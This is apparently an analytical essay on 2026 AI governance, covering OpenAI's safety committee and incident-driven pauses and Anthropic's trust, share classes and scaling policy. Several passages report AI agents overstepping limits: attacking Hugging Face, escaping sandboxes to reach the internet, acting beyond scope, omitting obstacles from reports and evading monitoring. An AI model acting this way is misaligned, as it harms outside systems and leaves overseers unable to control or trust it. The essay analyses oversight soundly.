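OpenAI had chances to stop the evaluation before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. According to Not For Private Gain, the company realised its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it. It is not public whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

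#### The August pauses

OpenAI described its response to the incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting that work continue. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and set its strictest security requirements for work on the model. A significant number of projects were still waiting to meet those requirements 11 days later.

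For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The pause was temporary, but OpenAI will keep paying for the monitoring as long as it maintains the system.

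OpenAI presented all this as the company's own decision and did not mention the SSC in its announcement. Management probably made the decision, perhaps after consulting the committee. An ordinary corporation might well have done the same in OpenAI's position, since OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems and Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. In June, when no outsider was watching, OpenAI's staff let the tests run. The change by August suggests that exposure mattered, though by then OpenAI also understood much better what its models could do.

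#### Astra's release

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The company limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and gave other customers a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The release began only 27 days after the first warning about Astra.

OpenAI announced isolated test environments, tighter control of tools and extra monitoring before the release, so it could say it had kept its framework's promise to specify safeguards before developing a Critical model further. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have specified earlier. The framework was then 17 months old and did not mention that the SSC could stop a release even when a model met the company's thresholds.

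Under that framework, the decision belonged to Altman or his designated deputy. It is not publicly known whether the SSC approved it. The restriction cost OpenAI sales to customers who wanted the model for advanced security work, but most customers could still pay to use its other capabilities. After about nine weeks, OpenAI began selling powerful cyber tools to vetted customers as GPT-6 Cyber. The safeguards limited what people could do with Astra, but the Critical rating did little to slow its general release.

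#### The September pause

In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, but it still stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

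This pause is better evidence of internal caution than the one in August, because no outside company had announced an attack and OpenAI stopped more of its work after what it described as a smaller incident. But OpenAI was under outside pressure by then. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general was investigating the July attack. A second serious breach would have been much harder to excuse than the first.

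The pause also shows how little outsiders can check. OpenAI resumed training 22 days before it announced this on 23 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the day before the announcement, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

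The SSC's approval right covers safety practices during development, so it arguably extended to restarting the training. OpenAI has since written that its decisions about moving models between stages "may be reviewed" by the Safety Advisory Group and "overseen" by the SSC. That wording could describe a committee that approves every important step or one that hears about some of them afterwards.

Altman and Brockman argued in an essay on 30 November that the pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. They said OpenAI often has to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. They proposed that all companies show they have adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability. This resembles the common minimum that made both teams safer in the race model.

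The 11-day pause probably did OpenAI only modest harm. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, so the pause took up about 15% of the time between them, and staff could do other work while it lasted. Ryan also reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 70% in the third quarter. That quarter included the whole of the August pause, but it ended too soon to show what the September pause might cost in later sales.

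#### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done. An agent with these faults might change files a customer had told it to leave alone and not tell them.

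OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to fix these problems. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and the company had just spent two months explaining what its agents had done to other people's systems. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of its willingness to protect outsiders than a delay over biological weapons would have been. It still put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because for nearly two months the company had to compete with Anthropic using an older model, although GPT-6 Astra remained on sale.

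GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for GPT-6.1, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, according to the safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 and still slightly worse than GPT-6, but a fair comparison would need GPT-6.1's results.

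GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to outsiders that it rated High for AI self-improvement, the category for models that could speed up AI research. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and released the model a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI advertised lower costs and told customers they could get more done within their usage limits. OpenAI had held back one model for safety reasons, then widened access with a more capable one.

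Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the SSC insisted on shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI said "we" had held the model back, as it did with the pauses, and did not mention the committee. That omission is only weak evidence that the committee was inactive, because the two earlier delays became known only when Kolter had to testify.

#### The stock market listing

OpenAI was considering a delay to its listing before the breach in July, and its original motive was to get a higher price. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported on 29 June that Altman was considering 2027 because he wanted a valuation of $1 trillion.

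In September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it was seeking no more than $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, because fewer investors were interested than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Some investors may have worried about the pauses and the security incidents, and others may have thought the price too high.

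A stock market listing would give more people a reason to press OpenAI for growth, and would let investors with much smaller stakes sue over how its directors balance competing interests. The mission-only rule should protect directors from such suits over safety decisions. The foundation keeps its power to appoint directors for as long as it holds the Class N shares, and the memorandum contains no exception for a listing. Not For Private Gain has still asked OpenAI to confirm that this power and the SSC's contract will both remain in force after a listing.

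### Staff as a check

In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition for more caution, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI's leaders have good reason to take that number seriously, because employees used their power in 2023 to bring back the chief executive.

Staff also won at least one argument with Brockman, OpenAI's president. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and begins on 1 June, when the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave employees a preview of a company post about AI policy and politics. The dispute therefore seems to have been about OpenAI's political position. It is evidence that employees can make a senior executive back down, but not that they can stop a release.

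Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure people can still monitor AI models. Jasmine Wang helped lead the programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage.

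On 8 October the three published a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. They said they had acted within the working norms of the time and had not leaked information to the press. Wang, who for recruiting had access to an executive's email, said she had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

In posts collected in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a manager had told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, and had put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni wrote that the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

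OpenAI rejected this account the next day. Its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. Their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

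The published evidence does not settle who is right. The researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct as normal, and OpenAI has given no verifiable details, citing its practice of keeping employment matters private. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have broken a rule about what he could tell METR while the company was, as the letter says, still writing its rules for such investigations.

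How the dismissals affect other employees depends less on OpenAI's real reason for them than on what employees think it was. Someone who has noticed a skipped test may now keep quiet for fear of breaking a rule. This matters for the SSC because employees are its best source of information that has not passed through management. The committee was well placed to examine the dismissals, since investors and executives do not choose its members. OpenAI's research leaders gave the company's public reply, and it is not known whether the committee made its own inquiries.

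The first of the letter's three requests was that OpenAI not use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR and other outside assessors, whom Altman had promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR among the company's first four assessors, so this did not happen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of what Altman had pledged.

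The researchers also asked OpenAI not to go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor. The safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than six weeks later, said the model evaded such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. OpenAI did not treat this result as a reason to hold the model back. It says it shares the researchers' goal and wants a commitment from the whole industry.

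Their last request was for open discussion between OpenAI's staff and outside safety experts. The four new assessors can talk to employees. But one of them, Apollo Research, can publish what it learns from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms thezvi quotes from Apollo. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

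## Anthropic's trust and share classes

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders used to work at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024). OpenAI had put a charity in control of the whole company, while Anthropic had set up a trust that could choose some of its directors.

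### The design of 2023

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft its structure as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which at first let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money.

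Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, none of whom could have a financial stake in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or when a request would plainly take far more effort than it was worth.

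The trustees need only ensure that Anthropic strikes much the same balance that the law already requires of a public benefit corporation's directors. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers describe any rule that puts safety first. California's memorandum with OpenAI is stricter, since it makes the mission the only consideration in safety decisions.

Anthropic said in 2023 that it wanted the trustees to focus on extreme events and did not expect them to intervene in everyday commercial strategy. One of its examples was making sure that the company's leaders carefully evaluate future models for catastrophic risks rather than prioritizing being first to market. A dispute over releasing a dangerous model therefore falls within the trust's role.

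### The supermajority clause and its critics

Anthropic's lawyers provided three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Morley and his colleagues called this last route a failsafe against the trustees' own actions. Anthropic included it because the trust was an experiment, and experiments rarely work perfectly the first time. Without the clause, nobody could have removed incompetent or obstructive trustees, because only the trustees elect their successors. The required supermajority rose over time, on the theory that Anthropic would need to experiment less as the stakes grew.

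Stein-Perlman (2024), who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that outsiders could not judge the clause because Anthropic had published neither the percentages nor the trust agreement. If a few investors held most of the votes, they might easily reach a supermajority. They might not even need to vote, since trustees who knew they could lose their powers might avoid doing anything investors disliked. Stein-Perlman also found the secrecy suspicious, because he could not see what Anthropic would lose by publishing the percentages unless they made the trust look weak.

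He then obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware and reported its terms in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. From November 2025, changing the trust's rights would require either 85% of all votes or separate approval by 75% of the founders' voting stock, half of the preferred stock from the first funding round, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. At least 75% of the board would also have to agree. On a board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the trust's three.

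Israel also said that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they could not help anyone reach those high thresholds. Stein-Perlman later wrote that he tentatively found the thresholds reasonable. He had also worried about a clause that let some stockholders enforce the trust agreement. In the comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he wrote that an independent person had told him the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules.

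His complaint about the trust agreement still stands. The certificate protects the trust's share, but the agreement governs the trustees who hold it. The agreement was still not public in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that trading began in the week of the third anniversary of Altman's dismissal.

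The prospectus created five classes of common stock. Only one was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table combines accounts of the filing from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and thezvi.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
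| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google, and a fund for public benefit | None on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

General votes include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' 50.1% of the vote is fixed, so issuing new Class A shares would not dilute it. It also does not depend on how much of the company they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

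Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share, and a majority of them decides how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Any four founders can therefore outvote the other three and every public investor. Amodei has one of the seven votes, so unlike a founder with a personal voting majority, he cannot control the company alone.

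Class E is the most unusual of the five share classes. By thezvi's reading, employees receive its votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The votes expire when the founders' share does.

### Who appoints the seventh director

Reports of the listing disagree about how many of the seven directors the trust controls. NPR says that the trust appoints four and that the founders effectively control the other three. The Associated Press, in an article published by Boston 25 News, describes the filing in more detail. It says that the trust elects three directors on its own, and that other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

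The two versions are compatible, but the Associated Press's is more exact. Four seats belong to the trust's class of directors, but the trust can fill only three of them freely. After a close reading of the filing, thezvi also finds that the trust has a majority, but calls one of the seats "trickier".

The founders' influence over the committee comes from an exemption in Nasdaq's rules. A listed company normally needs an independent nominating committee, but a "controlled company" does not. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of its board. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee. The exemption therefore helps the founders limit the trust's majority in practice.

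The trust seems to have lost power at the listing. According to loops, the earlier certificate let it elect four of seven directors, with no mention of a committee's consent. But one of those four seats was vacant in October 2026, and the chief executive could break a tied vote, so the trust had no working majority then either.

### How the trust can end

Dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. The trustees' consent is not among these conditions. Any one co-founder can therefore block dissolution, and outside investors cannot force it however many shares they buy.

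It is less clear how much the shareholder vote adds. If the founders' Class F share counts at its usual 50.1%, the seven founders can win the vote alone if they agree. If it does not count, they need more than half of the remaining votes, some of which could come from their own staff. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who had written about OpenAI's crisis, told NPR that founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise its rights. thezvi also reads the filing as letting the two groups overrule the trust together. Both readings suggest that employees' votes matter, but they don't settle whether the founders need them.

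The new rule moves power from investors to founders, compared with the thresholds that Stein-Perlman found. Under the old certificate, investors holding 85% of the votes could have changed the trust's rights over the founders' objections, if the board agreed. Dissolving the trust now requires the founders' support, but they may need less support from others.

### A delay that the founders oppose

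Suppose Anthropic plans to release a profitable model in 30 days. The trustees want to hold it for three months so that staff can run more tests, and all seven founders want to release it on time.

The trustees cannot order a delay, so they have to persuade the board. They cannot dismiss Amodei either, because they act only through the directors they choose, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Their three directors might vote for the delay while the three elected by the founders' votes oppose it.

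If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is three to three. A tied motion normally fails, so management's plan stands and Anthropic releases the model on day 30. The founders win without ending the trust or calling a shareholder vote.

If the seventh director votes for the delay, the board can order it by four votes to three. It could also replace Amodei by the same margin. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to remove any of the four directors in the majority, because all four belong to the trust's class. They would have to end the trust before they could replace them. A listed company usually needs several weeks to call a shareholder meeting, so much of the three months would pass before the founders could reverse the decision. The trustees would probably get most of their delay, but the founders might end the trust in response.

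That possibility gives the trustees a reason to give way before any vote. The founders could also threaten to resign and take much of the staff with them, whatever shares they hold. OpenAI's board had a clear legal majority in 2023, but that did not help it once most employees were ready to leave.

The trustees may also find that their own directors disagree with them. They could vote to remove a director quickly, since the trust holds the only Class T share, but they might struggle to find a successor in time. Jay Kreps, a technology executive whom the trust had appointed, left the board on 22 May 2026, and his seat was still vacant 138 days later, on 7 October. A three-month delay would have ended by then. Even with replacements, the trust would have only three votes of its own. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to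 remove a majority".

The founders therefore win unless the seventh director sides with the trustees, and that director probably needed the founders' approval to join the board.

The result changes if the founders disagree among themselves. If Daniela Amodei, who was a director in October, agreed with the trustees, the other six founders would still control the Class F share, but they could not dissolve the trust without her. Her vote and those of the trust's three directors would make four votes for the delay, which is enough whoever holds the seventh seat.

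### A delay that only outside shareholders oppose

Suppose the founders and trustees want the delay and every outside investor objects. Management can postpone the release the same day, without a shareholder vote. If the investors try to replace directors at the next annual meeting, they lose by 49.9% to 50.1%, and they cannot replace the three directors whom the trust elects. They can sue, but the law gives a public benefit corporation's directors wide discretion.

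Investors can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would hurt the founders, who each have a stake worth more than $20 billion by NPR's figures. Amazon and Google have no general voting rights, but Anthropic needs their computing power. Neither kind of pressure can force Anthropic to release a model if the founders are willing to accept the consequences.

Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Gadinis told NPR that the alignment of trust and founders had helped them delay the model's release for several months, but he added that "this was at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". The founders may be less willing to wait when a rival is ahead, and the trustees would then be more likely to oppose them.

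### After most of the founders have left

The founders' supervoting share ends once most of them are no longer involved. Ordinary shareholders will then decide the elections that the founders now control. According to The Standard, the board will also split into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, with one group up for election each year.

Suppose the trustees want a three-month delay at that point and a new chief executive, backed by investors, does not. The trust would still have its three directors and, with no founders controlling the nominating committee, a better chance of getting an ally into the seventh seat and winning by four to three. Investors could not quickly undo that majority. If the three trust directors' seats came up for election in different years, investors would need three annual meetings to replace them all.

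The staggered terms could also slow the trustees' efforts to replace directors. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove directors from a board with staggered terms only for misconduct or a similar cause, unless the company's certificate says otherwise. The trust would need such an exception to keep its power to replace its directors at will.

It is also uncertain who could end the trust by then. If departed founders must still consent, one retired founder could block its termination; otherwise, a simple majority of investors might be able to end it. Anthropic's filing provides for the trust's stock disappearing or passing to someone who does not share the mission. Directors would then still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but those would not require them to delay anything.

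thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. He also thinks this will come well after the date by which Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If he is right, the trust will be strongest when the decisions that it was set up to influence are already in the past.

### Protection from investors and control by founders

The structure protects Anthropic from its investors, who cannot choose a majority of the board, buy control or end the trust. The prospectus warned them that the company might make decisions that conflict with its short-, medium- or long-term financial interests. Shareholders in an ordinary listed company could campaign to replace its directors if they held back the company's best model for a year, but such a campaign would fail at Anthropic.

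Shielding a company from its investors helps safety only when the investors are pushing it to move faster. The Straits Times cites Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety after resisting shareholder activists on such issues for years. If Anthropic's founders became careless, pension funds that wanted more caution could not outvote them either.

Anthropic justifies giving the founders so much power by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their record gives this some support, since they left OpenAI together, have stayed united for more than five years and have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make sure its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. His shares let him keep that promise when investors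 object, but nobody can hold him and the other founders to it if they change their minds.

Critics are right that the founders' votes entrench their control, but control by seven people is safer than control by one. Four founders would have to agree before the group could use its votes to push for a reckless release, and all seven would have to agree before it could dissolve the trust. This protection is limited because the founders are close colleagues, two are siblings, and all stand to gain the most from the company's success.

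The trust adds a check only in certain circumstances. It can slow the founders down when they are divided or when the seventh director is independent-minded. Over several years it can also choose directors who will ask harder questions, which may matter more than any single vote. But against seven founders who agree, it has only three votes, the right to information and whatever attention its members could attract by resigning. Tallarita's example of a fight between the trust and the founders was a proposal to hold a model back for a couple of months for extra tests, and in that fight the founders could probably remove the trust.

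The structure supports caution when the founders want it. If the trustees favoured a release and the founders did not, management could withhold the model. So the most important safeguard at Anthropic is still what its founders believe about the risks.

### The trust's record and expertise

The trust is not publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's management or removed a director. The trustees may have agreed with every important decision, or have objected in private. The public learned from court testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had twice asked for a model to be delayed, so the lack of publicly known cases is weak evidence that the trust has done nothing. Gadinis expects the listing to reveal more, because investors will ask questions and Anthropic will want their confidence.

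The trust's appointments are public, and it was slow to make them. Anthropic had planned for it to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023, but announced Kreps only in May 2024. In November 2024 the trust gained its main power, the right to elect a majority of the board, but it took about 17 months to use it fully. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's directors made up a majority, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. That majority ended about five weeks later, when Kreps left.

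The trust has mostly chosen experienced executives. When it appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025, its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, cited his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to addressing AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan's background is useful because drug companies have to prove that a product is safe before they sell it, but neither man specializes in how AI systems fail.

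The trustees once had more of that knowledge. The first five included Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. Later appointees included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose expertise Anthropic described as law, governance and international affairs, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. A commenter who returned to Stein-Perlman's post in 2026 counted three trustees (Shah, Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist), although the design calls for five.

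The commenter thought the group was well suited to handling foreign policy and economic disruption, but less suited to handling the danger of people losing control of AI. thezvi similarly calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In a dispute over whether to run three more months of tests, the trustees would have to judge whether the tests were necessary. Without technical experts of their own, they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff, who work for the founders.

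## Anthropic's release and access decisions in 2026

Anthropic's founders can outvote its public investors and could probably overcome its trustees too, so the company's caution depends mostly on its leaders' choices. In 2026 they rewrote their promise to pause, restricted a model that was unusually good at hacking, refused two of the Pentagon's demands and began to slow some of their work.

### The promise to pause

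Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required stricter ones as models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original explanation that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, and this promise did not depend on what rivals did.

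Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet.

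Anthropic's plans for itself are close to its recommendations for the industry on familiar dangers, but differ widely from them on the most advanced models. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation on chatbots that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that developers show that even hackers backed by leading states could not exploit or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all its critical development work and publish its findings, with no guarantee that these steps will be enough.

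Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which it lists in an appendix on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
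| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" currently means able to achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. AI may be close to that threshold. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, although METR used a different comparison period.

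Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in March, cannot yet show that it is safe, and expects no rival to have a comparable one before September. Anthropic has promised to wait in this situation. If it learns in May that a rival will have a comparable model in June, the promise no longer applies, even though Anthropic knows no more about the danger than it did in March. The appendix also contains no promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to compromise on safety is greatest.

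#### Who approves an exception

Under version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's directors were not yet a majority of the board in February, so they could not have decided the matter alone.

The same two executives normally decide whether Anthropic's assessment of a model's risks is adequate. But version 3.0 also gave the trustees a power that does not come from their shares. Both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if a major reason for Anthropic's decision to go ahead is that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

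On paper this is a veto, and it applies to the close races that the appendix leaves out. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and could conclude that the argument about rivals played only a minor role. The board could also remove the veto after consulting the trustees, even if they disagreed.

#### The case for the change

One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for rewriting the policy was that it had found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

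Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as models became more dangerous, but by February 2026 the US government had become more interested in competitiveness. Finally, some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to implement alone. The RAND Corporation had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

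Its main argument was that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. The race model supports this argument for small slowdowns in a close race, but not for large slowdowns.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, offered a better argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If finding a danger would force a company to stop, its testers have a reason not to find it. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Removing the requirement to stop should make testing more honest, but it also gives an alarming result fewer consequences.

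#### The critics' reply

Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when rivals made no similar commitments, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He had asked them about a separate promise not to push AI capabilities forward, and they had told him to hold Anthropic to the policy instead.

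thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had given up firm barriers to release and would now rely on arguments that seemed reasonable to Anthropic itself. The writer still preferred an open retreat to a quiet breach. There had been a less open one before. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level without first defining the fourth in the detail it had promised in 2023, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

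Other critics see a commercial pattern. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic loosened its policy in steps, each at a higher valuation, and dropped the pause in the month it raised $30 billion. The timing alone proves little, because Anthropic's valuation was rising throughout, so any change would have come at a higher valuation. SaferAI, which grades companies on how they manage risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the 2024 revision and to 1.7 a year later.

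Anthropic's own explanation is better evidence that competition mattered. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". In 2024, the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient.

California's statute on frontier AI does not restore the old promise. Gallagher describes how Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the statute. The state can enforce only that vague document, so Anthropic's more detailed promises are voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the appendix on competitors.

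### Mythos and Fable 5

In April, within about two months of dropping the pause, Anthropic announced that only selected partners could use Claude Mythos, its best model, because internal tests had shown that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. NPR reports that Fable 5 had extra safeguards to restrict dangerous cyber, biological and chemical uses.

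Anthropic's written policy does not seem to have required it to restrict Mythos. The February version's table of dangerous capabilities covers biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. It is also not clear that Anthropic had a "highly capable" model in the sense that would have triggered its promise to delay. Its leaders probably restricted Mythos because they thought it was right, or because they feared the consequences of a disaster.

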